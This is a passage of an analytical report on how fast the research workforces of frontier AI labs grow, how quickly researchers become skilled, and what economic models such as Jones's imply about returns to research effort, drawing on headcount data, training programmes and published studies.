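| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | The Information |
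| Anthropic | June 2026 | Roughly 5,000 | Mentat |

OpenAI's staff grew twelvefold between February 2023 and March 2026, or by a factor of about 2.2 a year. Anthropic's grew by a factor of about 3.1 a year between late 2023 and June 2026, if the June 2026 figure is right. OpenAI's plan for the end of 2026 would keep its staff growth roughly on trend.

From 2016 to February 2023, OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of only about 1.4 a year, much more slowly than it did afterwards. Hiring therefore sped up about a year before the acceleration that Epoch found in its capabilities index, as one would expect if extra staff helped cause it. This evidence is weak because it comes from one company, and because many of the people OpenAI hired after 2022 sell products or look after customers for the large business that ChatGPT created.

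Firms such as RocketReach, PitchBook and LeadIQ sell their own staff estimates. In autumn 2025, estimates that relied mostly on such firms put OpenAI at about 7,400 people, Google DeepMind at about 6,700 and Anthropic at 2,300. By these estimates, staff numbers were growing 2.0-fold a year at OpenAI, 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind and 2.4-fold at Anthropic. Epoch's data at the time implied slower growth at OpenAI, 1.7-fold a year, and faster growth at Anthropic, 3-fold.

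The sources use different methods to count staff. Epoch AI tries to count full-time, permanent staff from company statements and press reports for *AI companies*, its database of staff, revenue and spending. The market-research firms don't fully explain their methods, but some collect profiles from LinkedIn, where contractors and interns may also name OpenAI as their employer. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned against the higher figures for the company, and press reports from November 2025 and March 2026 give figures far below 7,400. Epoch's approach looks more reliable for counting staff.

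Overcounting researchers by the same factor every year doesn't affect the growth rate. A firm that always reports twice the true number still gets its growth right, but if the factor changes, the growth rate will be wrong. Imprecise dates can also distort it. Some estimates give only a year, and placing them in a different month can change the growth rate by as much as 0.4, for example from 2.0 to 2.4 times a year.

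Staff counts in press reports may already be months old when they are published, as Epoch AI notes. If OpenAI had grown from 3,000 to 4,500 employees in four months, as the reported counts suggest, its staff would have been growing more than threefold a year. The earlier count of "more than 3,000" was more likely out of date. Epoch has only 51 staff counts for its 11 companies, so a single old number can matter. To estimate current staff, Epoch assumes that growth has continued at the average rate of the previous six months. That works for a rough calculation of revenue per employee, but the extended figures can't be used to measure growth because they would only reproduce Epoch's assumption.

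DeepMind's headcount isn't fully comparable with the other two. OpenAI's total includes lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, while many of the people who do those jobs for DeepMind work elsewhere in Google. Google also merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in 2023, which enlarged DeepMind without adding anyone to the field.

Outsourcing affects all these counts. Epoch, for instance, leaves out part-time data contractors. In March 2026, xAI was advertising 27 jobs in human data, while other labs mostly outsource this work or advertise it less. If a lab brings its data work in-house, its headcount rises even when the same people do the same work.

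### How many lab employees do research

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how many of their employees are researchers, but their job postings give some idea of where their hiring is headed. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) categorizes the positions open in early March 2026. Research made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share for sales and related jobs rose from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI.

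Those percentages describe the people the companies want to hire rather than their current staff, but they can still change an estimate of growth a great deal. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and plans to have 8,000, a net gain of 3,500. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of the 4,500 did research. If 7 percent of the added employees were researchers, the research staff would grow by 245, or about a quarter, while the company grew by 78 percent.

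The true figure is probably higher, because advertisements may miss many research hires. The newsletter article *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* found only seven research openings at OpenAI across ten named research teams. Its possible explanations include that the teams were full or that OpenAI recruits researchers privately. Private recruitment seems plausible in a small profession where companies compete for well-known people. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that one posting can lead to ten hires or none.

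It is also unclear which jobs count as "research." Anthropic was recruiting people to build practice environments for training models, and OpenAI had 21 openings, mostly for engineers, related to designing its own chips. Whatever the job title, such work can speed up AI progress as much as a new algorithm does.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* may provide better hiring data, since it includes a daily archive of both labs' job postings, updated to late November 2026. An analyst could at least separate long-vacant jobs from probable hires by tracking when the company removes each posting. For now, a lab's total staff growth is best treated as an upper limit on the growth of its research staff, because sales jobs have made up a growing share of openings.

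### The whole field or the few labs at the frontier

The choice of which group to include in the calculation changes the answer more than any of the errors above, and a better count of any one group would not settle that choice.

In a hypothetical field of 10,000 researchers, 500 work at one lab. In a year the lab triples to 1,500, and the field grows by a fifth to 12,000. Of the 1,000 people who join the lab, 700 come from universities and rival companies, and 300 are new to research. Another 1,700 newcomers start work elsewhere.

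| | Start of year | End of year | Growth | Log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | 500 | 1,500 | 3.0× | 1.10 |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 10,500 | 1.1× | 0.10 |
| Whole field | 10,000 | 12,000 | 1.2× | 0.18 |

The 700 people who changed employers account for most of the lab's growth but did not add to the field's. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled that year, and headcount were the only input to research, the estimated returns to research effort would be an ordinary 1.0 based on the lab's growth, but an extraordinary 6.0 based on the field's slower growth.

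Moves between employers are common enough to affect company headcounts. Fortune (2025) reports, using data from the venture capital firm SignalFire, that engineers were more likely to leave OpenAI or DeepMind for Anthropic than to go the other way. Part of Anthropic's growth therefore came from engineers leaving its rivals.

Adding the frontier labs together removes these moves from the count. The market-research figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind sum to 16,400 people in autumn 2025, up 1.7 times from about 9,400 a year earlier if each company grew at its estimated rate. Using 3,000 people for OpenAI and Epoch's growth rates for OpenAI and Anthropic lowers the growth to 1.6 times. Either way, the three labs together grew more slowly than Anthropic or OpenAI did in the market-research data, because DeepMind was large and grew slowly. These totals still include people who moved from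 universities and other companies, and staff who do no research.

Counting only researchers at the frontier labs makes sense if the aim is to explain the best models. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, and academia produced one. But academia produced 68 percent of AI papers in 2024, and industry produced 11 percent. Most people who write AI papers have never had enough chips to test an idea at the scale of a frontier model, and they can't see the methods that the labs keep secret.

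The case for the wider count is that labs read public research and hire the people who did it. A list of notable models leaves out the people who devised the methods those models use. An academic may also contribute to frontier progress years later, through former students.

A compromise is to count each outside researcher as a fraction $w$ of a lab researcher. In the example, the research workforce then grows from $500 + 9{,}500w$ to $1{,}500 + 10{,}500w$. If outsiders contribute nothing, it triples. If ten outsiders contribute as much as one lab researcher, it grows by a factor of 1.8, and if everyone counts equally, by a factor of 1.2. Nobody has measured $w$, and it could well have fallen as experiments became more expensive and labs published less.

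If $w$ is below one, moving a researcher into a lab counts as an increase in research effort. That can be right, because someone who had a few chips at a university may get thousands at a lab and accomplish far more, but part of that gain comes from experiment compute.

Moving people around also can't sustain fast growth for long. If the imaginary lab kept tripling while the field grew by a fifth each year, its share of all researchers would rise from 5 percent to 12.5, 31 and then 78 percent. In the fourth year, it would need almost twice as many researchers as exist. Real labs face a similar limit on a longer timescale. If Anthropic's 5,000 employees tripled every year, they would number nearly 11 million by mid-2033. The whole American technology industry employs about 6.4 million people today.

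Labs can put off this limit by hiring physicists, mathematicians and software engineers from outside AI, which also makes the field grow faster. They can also give research work to AI agents, which none of these headcounts include. But a workforce that takes in many newcomers has less experience on average, so its headcount grows faster than its ability to do research.

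## Measuring how fast researchers become skilled

Skill could help explain fast AI progress in two ways. Newcomers may now become competent sooner, or the average researcher may be more skilled. Average skill can fall even while newcomers learn faster, because fast hiring increases the share of beginners.

### A model of learning time

Suppose that headcount grows by a factor of $G$ every year, nobody leaves, and each newcomer takes $T$ years to become competent. Today's competent researchers are then the people who had joined by $T$ years ago, when headcount was smaller by a factor of $G^T$. Writing $N(t)$ for headcount in year $t$,

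$$\text{competent share} = \frac{N(t-T)}{N(t)} = G^{-T}.$$

| Yearly growth of headcount | Competent share if T = 2 years | Competent share if T = 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 69% | 83% |
| 3× | 11% | 33% |

Average skill in a field can fall even when its researchers learn faster. Suppose a field grows 1.2-fold a year and needs two years to train a researcher. If growth then rises to threefold a year while better courses cut training to one year, the competent share falls from 69 to 33 percent once growth has steadied. If a beginner gets 30 percent as much done as a competent researcher, average skill falls by about a third.

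OpenAI's staff grew about 1.4-fold a year before 2023 and about 2.2-fold a year afterwards. If every new hire were a beginner who needed a year to become competent, the competent share of its staff would have fallen from 71 to 45 percent. To keep that share at 71 percent, the company would have had to cut the training time to five months.

The competent workforce grows at the logarithmic rate

$$g_C = n\left(1-\frac{dT}{dt}\right), \qquad n = \ln G.$$

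If $T$ stays the same, the competent workforce grows at the same rate as headcount, whether training takes six months or six years. Shortening training speeds up growth only while $T$ is falling. For example, if a field that triples every year cuts $T$ from two years to one over five years, the logarithm of its competent workforce grows 20 percent faster during those five years and then returns to its old growth rate. Faster training could therefore help explain a short burst of progress, such as a speed-up around 2024.

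The total gain from faster training is also limited, because $T$ can't fall below zero. If a field grows 1.2-fold a year and training starts at two years, even instant learning would increase its competent workforce by at most 44 percent. Dilution slows the growth of the competent workforce only while hiring accelerates. At a steady rate of hiring, however fast, the competent share stays constant.

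The model fails most badly for companies that hire people who are already trained, as frontier labs often do. Fortune describes demand for leading researchers as far above supply, and names people who came to Anthropic from OpenAI and Google. If a fraction $q$ of new staff arrive competent, the competent share becomes

$$G^{-T} + q\,(1-G^{-T}).$$

With $q$ at 80 percent and staff tripling every year, the share is 82 percent for a two-year $T$ and 87 percent for a one-year $T$, so training time hardly matters. Faster training would help most in groups that grow this fast, but they mostly hire people trained elsewhere. The field as a whole has to train its own researchers, and it grows too slowly to gain much from training them faster.

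People also leave. The talent report *#2 AI Labs* finds that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. If people leave at a steady rate, we have to multiply the competent share by the fraction who stay for $T$ years. At OpenAI's retention rate, the 11 percent in the table would become about 7 percent. But many of those who leave join a rival lab, so their skill stays in the field.

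A more basic simplification is treating competence as something researchers reach on a particular day. Someone may be able to run other people's experiments after a month but need several years to learn to choose good problems. The value of $T$ depends on which of these skills counts as competence, and studies of training rarely specify which one they use.

### Whether there is more to learn

Training time could well be rising, because newcomers have more to learn as a field grows. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2008) combined American patent records with the birth dates of about 55,000 inventors. Among people who first patented something between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average number of inventors per patent rose from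 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the 1990s, and inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields. The birth dates came from a public website that matched only a quarter of the inventors Jones looked up, and that quarter was not a random sample.

Inventors in fields with a lot of earlier knowledge specialized more and worked in larger teams, but they did not start later than inventors in other fields. Jones explains this by career choice. If one field demanded much more training for the same income, fewer people would enter it, and those who did would learn a narrower part of it. So in AI, too, the burden could grow without lengthening $T$. Researchers would qualify at the same age as before but know a smaller part of the field, so they would need more colleagues to finish a project.

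Jones reports in *Age and Great Invention* (2008) that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors also make their major contributions later in life than their counterparts did a century ago, and that they don't make up for the late start by achieving more in old age. Each person therefore contributes less over a career.

Even so, a trend as slow as the one in patents would have little effect on the growth of the workforce. If training time rises by 0.66 years per decade, $dT/dt$ is 0.066. In the model, this lowers the growth of the competent workforce by less than 7 percent, for instance from 20 percent a year to 18.6. If training time fell at the same pace, growth would rise by the same small amount.

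AI papers show some of the signs that Jones found in patents. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that the average number of authors per paper rose between 2005 and 2020 for university teams, company teams and mixed teams. The numbers of authors and references per paper in long-established AI journals also rose between 1983 and 2023. But neither trend is good evidence of a heavier burden of knowledge. Large experiments need more engineers whether or not anyone has more to learn, and search engines make it easier to find papers to cite. Norms about who counts as an author have probably changed too.

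AI may also make old knowledge unnecessary unusually often. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tracked the nouns in 7.2 million computer science papers, treating each noun as an idea that "dies" after three years out of regular use. More ideas died after breakthroughs such as the Transformer, sometimes with a delay. A student who starts after such a change can skip much of what earlier students had to learn. However, breakthroughs had a weaker effect on idea deaths in AI than in other parts of computer science, and a word's disappearance from abstracts is only a rough sign that people no longer need the idea.

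Jones's best evidence was the age at which people first invented something. No comparable data series exists for AI researchers, so nobody can say from direct measurement whether their training time has risen or fallen.

### Residencies and retraining

Programmes that turn outsiders into AI researchers give the most concrete figures for $T$. OpenAI runs a six-month residency for people from fields such as physics, mathematics and neuroscience. It launched the residency in April 2022 to replace two earlier programmes, and moved away from a set curriculum so that residents could work on active projects with its research teams. OpenAI expects residents to become full contributors within the six months, according to the job advertisement copied in Rise's *OpenAI Residency*.

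At an information session, OpenAI (2025) said that residents spend their first 60 to 90 days working closely with a mentor on a starter project, then take on a more important one with much less supervision. One resident who stayed on said that the job felt the same afterwards, except that residents had become a lot faster. According to *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025), nearly all residents who perform well are offered a permanent job, and everyone who had received an offer by then had accepted.

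Six months is how long OpenAI's residents need to switch to AI research after what may be ten years of relevant training, not how long it takes to train a researcher from scratch. OpenAI doesn't require a degree, but it tests applicants' mathematics and programming as strictly as it does for permanent staff, and it prefers people with an established research record in another field. One former resident had studied mathematics and spent several years as a quantitative researcher at hedge funds.

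The residency is also too small to have affected OpenAI's growth much. It takes about 30 people a year, while the company planned to add 3,500 employees in 2026. Even if only 7 percent of those employees were researchers, as its job postings suggested, residents would make up about one in eight new researchers.

Anthropic's fellowship for AI safety research has become shorter and larger. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that the first cohort had 10 to 15 people and lasted six months, and that more than 80 percent of them produced papers. The fellowship now lasts four months. Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, that over 65 percent of them have published work from the fellowship, and that over 35 percent of those in past cohorts have joined the company full-time. Fellows don't need a PhD or machine learning experience.

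The change from six months to four may not mean that $T$ fell, because the share of fellows who publish also seems to have fallen. That could be because recent fellows haven't had time to finish their papers, or because a larger programme has to be less selective. A published paper also doesn't show that a fellow can work independently, because Anthropic's mentors propose the projects and supervise them closely, and each fellow gets about $15,000 a month to spend on compute. Anthropic originally aimed for every fellow to produce a paper by the end of the programme, so the papers partly reflect how the company designed it.

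None of these figures shows how fast the same people would have learned without the programme. The *MATS alumni impact analysis* does report alumni's own estimates of how MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, affected their publications. About a fifth of the people surveyed had a PhD. Ten percent of alumni said MATS brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 percent said by one to six months. But 78 percent thought their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS. People are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, and participants who liked the programme may have been more willing to answer. If the answers are roughly right, though, the programme mainly led people to do research they would not otherwise have done, and brought publication forward for only about a quarter of them.

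If the whole field could train newcomers in six months instead of two years, and headcount grew 1.2-fold a year, the competent workforce would end up 31 percent larger. Spread over five years, this would add about 0.05 a year to the workforce's logarithmic growth rate. If algorithmic efficiency triples annually, its logarithmic growth rate is about 1.1 a year, so even this very optimistic improvement in training would explain little of the growth in efficiency unless the returns to research effort were enormous.

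### Experience and talent

Publication data show that many AI authors are beginners. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019), which covers a large archive of papers on language processing, reports that 44.9 percent of the people who published there in 2018 were doing so for the first time. The median author was in the second year since their first paper in the archive, and the mean was 5.4 years. A likely reason for so many first-time authors is that many students publish once or twice and then do something else. If nobody ever left, the number of authors would have to be growing 1.8-fold a year to produce that share. Some of the "beginners" may also be experienced researchers from neighbouring fields. The figures predate the boom that followed ChatGPT and are based on papers, so they are weak evidence about staff at today's frontier labs.

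Evidence about the people behind major advances is thin. Liang and colleagues found that papers published in 2015 by company-only teams were 74 percent more likely to be highly cited five years later than those from purely academic teams. This advantage remained after they accounted for the authors' seniority and the team's size and prestige, so more experienced authors don't explain it. The companies quite possibly did better because of their access to compute.

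*Turing Award elites revisited* (2021) examines the careers of winners of computer science's best-known prize, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The winners' periods of high output and influence came early, late or at scattered times in their careers. Such a small group of famous people can't establish a general rule, but their careers don't support the idea that researchers do their best work at a particular age.

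A much larger study reached a similar conclusion. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, collected about 200,000 publications by 2,453 computer science professors in the United States and Canada. On average, the number of papers a professor published per year rose until about five years after they were hired, fell for another five years, and then held steady. But only about a fifth of careers clearly followed the traditional pattern of a quick rise and a slow decline, so years of experience are a poor guide to one person's productivity. The study covers all of computer science, not just AI. It also leaves out people who had left academia by 2011, which probably makes careers look more successful than they are.

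In the same data, about 20 percent of the professors wrote half of the papers, so on average they published four times as much as the rest. This inequality matters for hiring if the most productive people would have worked in the field anyway. If 100 researchers with the same inequality together produce 100 units of research a year, the top 20 produce 50 units and the other 80 produce 0.625 each. Hiring 100 more people who resemble the other 80 would double headcount but raise output by only 63 percent, to 162.5 units. If the newcomers were as varied as the existing researchers, output would double too.

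Paper counts probably understate inequality in the value of research, since a paper that changes the field counts the same as one nobody uses. But they also give every co-author credit for work one person may have led. Inequality in the number of papers has also fallen, with the Gini coefficient (0 when everyone publishes equally, close to 1 when one person publishes everything) dropping from 0.62 in the 1970s to 0.40 in the 2000s.

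Pay suggests that the labs believe researchers differ far more than this. Lazarus says Meta's offers to elite researchers in 2025 reportedly reached more than $300 million over four years. Per year, that is over 350 times what an OpenAI resident earned. Skill doesn't explain all of that difference. A lab that hires a rival's top researcher learns something about the rival's methods and deprives it of a leader, and a person who decides how to use thousands of chips can be worth a lot even if they are only slightly better than the next candidate. Lazarus also mentions estimates, without giving their source, that only about 2,000 people in the world can advance large language models. If the estimates are even roughly right, most of the 16,000 or so staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind are not in this group, and total headcount is a bad measure of research skill.

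Are people who enter AI late weaker than those who were already there? Lu and colleagues followed 3.7 million authors and recorded 919,000 moves between AI and two other parts of computer science, systems and theory, with about 54 percent going into AI. With other characteristics held equal, authors were most likely to move into AI if they ranked around the 82nd percentile by number of publications. Ranking them by citations gave the same pattern. So the people who switched were not mainly those who had done badly elsewhere.

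Lu and colleagues' result on age seems inconsistent with their description of the switchers as mid-career. The probability of switching peaks at 31.8, but their methods define age as the number of years since a person's first publication, so someone who first published at 25 would be almost 57 at the peak. The result about publication rank is safer to rely on, though it describes people before they moved and doesn't show how good their work in AI was. It also leaves out students who started in AI, along with physicists and others who had never published in computer science.

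Peer review offers weak evidence of dilution. Lu and colleagues found that reviewers' stated confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 in 2017 to 2.9 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 5, across 73,089 reviews. They suggest that many reviewers are new to the field, that AI methods have spread into papers by people in other areas, and that conferences find it harder to match papers with experts. Only the first of these explanations involves dilution. The mix of conferences in the data also changed, with many appearing only from 2023 onwards, although Lu and colleagues rescaled the scores for each conference. The trend is consistent with a less experienced pool of reviewers, but it doesn't measure how much less skilled the average researcher has become, so analysts who adjust headcount for quality still have to guess the size of the adjustment.

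### Whether AI assistants speed up learning

AI assistants can explain an unfamiliar topic at any hour, which might shorten $T$. They can also do work that a beginner would have learned from. Experiments have found both effects.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 mostly junior software developers who had to learn Trio, a little-known programming library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and a randomly chosen half had access to a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

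The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. This gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, and one this large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Several people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it saved them.

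Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
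| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Most people who used AI to understand the library scored about the same as people without AI, so the assistant did not hurt their learning but did little to speed it up. The groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to work, so more curious or able people may have asked more questions. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, also cautions that a quiz taken a few minutes later may not predict lasting skill. The developers were told to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged them to copy code.

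*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite effect in a trial with 211 undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay, and a randomly chosen half could use ordinary AI tools. The students allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and 5.1 points higher a week later. They had spent 12 percent less time writing and 10 percent more time reading and searching for information.

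The two trials differ in what AI could take over. Shen and Tamkin's developers had to learn to write a certain kind of code, and the assistant could write it for them. The students had to learn facts and mechanisms, and AI mostly saved them writing time, some of which they spent reading. Students who used AI mainly for explanations kept their gains, while those who had it draft text wrote better essays only while they had access to it. Learning to do AI research involves both kinds of skill and knowledge, so the two results don't clearly predict how AI would affect it.

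People in both trials had AI for at most 35 minutes. David Autor and colleagues ran a three-month trial with experienced professionals, comparing lawyers who had a specialized AI tool with lawyers who worked as usual (Autor 2025, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*). According to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), the trial included 133 lawyers from 11 firms, and AI raised the quality of their work by about a third of a standard deviation. When the lawyers later worked without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did 0.45 standard deviations better than seniors who hadn't, but junior lawyers showed no average gain. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao 2026) adds that the juniors' results became more spread out, with more good scores and more poor ones, which suggests that AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others.

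If the same holds in AI research, assistants would raise average skill by helping people who already know the field, and would make newcomers more unequal, without lowering the average time to competence, $T$. Patent law differs greatly from machine learning, though, and beginners in other jobs have done better. Yao cites a study of call-centre workers who, after using an AI assistant, handled chats faster than they had before using it, even when it was down.

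Yao's own data come from Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Its users are relevant because the labs want people with very strong programming skills. Yao followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. For most users, an AI pattern one standard deviation stronger went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference of roughly 6 percent of the average gain. For users who had qualified for two elite contests that ban AI, there was no significant link. Among recent entrants who reached the university contest, a bigger shift towards the AI pattern went with better team scores, although the evidence is weak.

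Yao can't observe AI use directly, and someone who solves a problem at the first attempt may be good at programming or choose easy problems. The shift in practice style didn't closely follow the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. Still, the results fit the trials, in which the effect of AI depended on whether people kept practising. People who qualify for elite contests must be able to work without AI, and the labs may select for similar people when they test applicants' programming.

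No published trial has randomly assigned AI assistants to people learning AI research and then measured how soon they could work independently. Such a trial would be hard to run now because almost nobody in the field would agree to work without AI for a year. The assistants have also improved a lot since GPT-4o. A better assistant might explain things more clearly, but it can also complete more of a beginner's work, so it isn't obvious whether these improvements have helped or hindered learning.

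Tests taken without AI may measure the wrong thing, since researchers at the labs can use AI all day. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before, and 36.9 percent described such work. If competence means being able to do useful research with AI's help, $T$ may have fallen sharply in the last two years, even for people who have learned less. But much of that gain is work done by AI. An analyst who treats that work as human skill, and also counts AI agents as part of the research workforce, counts the same work twice.

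## How much progress each doubling of researchers brings

Even a perfect count of researchers, adjusted for their skill, wouldn't show how much they speed up AI progress. That takes an estimate of what extra researchers add. Nearly all such estimates rely on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. (Benjamin Jones, who studied the burden of knowledge, is a different economist.)

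### The Jones model

In the notation of Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the equation is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

This is a special case of the idea production function, with $E$ for research effort, $\lambda$ in place of $\varepsilon_R$ and $\beta$ in place of $1-\varepsilon_A$. A larger $\lambda$ means that extra effort speeds up research more, and a larger $\beta$ means that the difficulty of finding further gains rises faster. The constant $\theta$ sets the overall scale.

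Under steady growth the two effects cancel out, so $\lambda\,g_E = \beta\,g_A$ and

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_E}.$$

An analyst can therefore find $r$ by dividing one growth rate by the other, without knowing $\lambda$ or $\beta$.

Suppose a field doubles its research effort once, and effort then grows at its old rate. Progress immediately becomes $2^{\lambda}$ times as fast, but the extra gains make later ones harder to find, so progress slowly returns to its old pace. Efficiency ends up $2^{r}$ times as high as it would otherwise have been. For a chess engine, $\lambda$ is estimated at 0.39 and $r$ at 0.83, so progress is 31 percent faster at first and efficiency ends up about 1.8 times as high. In a field where efficiency triples every year, that is a permanent lead of about six months.

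The model also shows how quickly progress slows if the workforce stops growing. With effort fixed, $A^{\beta}$ rises by the same amount every year, so the growth rate of efficiency falls:

$$g_A(t) = \frac{g_0}{1+\beta\,g_0\,t}.$$

Suppose a field's efficiency is growing threefold a year when it stops hiring. With the chess engine's $\beta$ of 0.48, growth would slow to about 1.36-fold a year after five years and 1.19-fold after ten, even though nobody had left or become less able. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* likewise concludes that a fixed population of automated researchers can't sustain exponential growth in this kind of model. In an earlier growth model, Paul Romer set $\beta$ to zero, so a constant workforce was enough for a constant growth rate.

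### Estimates from the US economy, chess and computer science

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated $r$ for the whole US economy. They compared the number of researchers with total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men. Assuming $\lambda$ is 1, they found an $r$ of about 0.32. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) pairs 4 percent yearly growth in researchers with 1.25 percent growth in productivity, which implies almost the same value.

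Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom's data for 1948 to 2014, when productivity grew 1.41 percent a year and research effort 5.15 percent. Their best fit puts $r$ at about 0.25, but the data are only weak evidence that researchers matter at all. Productivity and effort rose so closely together that the 67 yearly figures are about as informative as three independent ones for estimating $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately. A version of the model in which extra researchers add nothing fits almost as well, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who thinks researchers drove US productivity needs other reasons, not that researchers are useless.

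The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Erdil and colleagues converted its rating gains since 2013 into savings in computing time, and measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Testing and efficiency didn't closely track each other, so they could estimate both exponents. They found an $r$ of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, and fairly good evidence that testing affects progress (p = 0.004). But computers run the tests, so this estimates the returns to experiments more than to people.

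Stockfish also shows how misleading it can be to estimate $r$ by dividing growth rates. Its efficiency grew 55 percent a year and the number of tests grew 23 percent, which gives an $r$ of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. Dividing is valid only when growth is steady, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. At the fitted $r$, the growth in testing could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year. If AI progress is likewise faster than the growth in research effort can sustain, dividing the growth rates will overestimate $r$ for AI too.

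For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by the number of different authors who had published in each field. They started from a very wide range of possible values of $r$, centred on 1, and updated it with that single observation. The table also includes a figure for algorithms in general from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

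| Field | Measure of effort | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (Bloom and colleagues) | Spending divided by wages | 0.32 | – |
| Stockfish | Tests per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
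| Algorithms in general | Programming jobs and degrees | About 4 | – |

All four medians based on author counts are above 1, but only the range for logic solvers excludes values below 1. That field also has some of the weakest data. Its estimated rate of progress comes from a paper's remark that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, and the usual assumption that hardware efficiency doubles every two years. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess estimate than to these four.

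The results also depend heavily on which authors the analyst counts. In computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and the published figures imply that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. That growth is so fast because the count covers only papers on both vision and deep learning, a method that few people used in 2012. The total number of AI papers grew less than 9 percent a year over roughly the same period. If the analyst used that total to measure research effort, $r$ would be about 11.

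Forethought bases its estimate for AI on the computer vision figure. For algorithms in general, it compares a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year with assumed workforce growth of about 7 percent a year. The 7 percent is based on American programming jobs, which increased about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and on computer science degrees, which increased 20- to 25-fold. Most of those programmers and graduates surely never tried to improve an algorithm, so Forethought rightly calls its assumptions questionable.

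It then raises its estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements such as post-training, which multiply the gains from better training algorithms, and perhaps by another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency figures miss. Its best guess for AI is therefore 1 to 4. These adjustments are generous because they add to the measured progress but not to the number of people behind it. People who work on post-training are researchers too, and leaving them out makes the other researchers look more productive.

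Forethought lowers its best guess for $r$ to between 0.5 and 2 when hardware is held constant, because growing computing power may have made much of the past progress possible. In its model, if $r$ exceeds 1, AI systems that did all the research could keep speeding up their own progress without more chips. This threshold has no special significance for human researchers.

### The hiring that a threefold gain would require

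By the same formula, if researchers alone drive progress and efficiency triples every year, the number of researchers must grow by a factor of $3^{1/r}$ a year.

| r | Yearly headcount growth for a 3× gain | Yearly headcount growth for a 10× gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (US economy) | 31× | 1,300× |
| 0.83 (Stockfish) | 3.8× | 16× |
| 1.4 (computer vision) | 2.2× | 5.2× |
| 4 (algorithms in general) | 1.3× | 1.8× |

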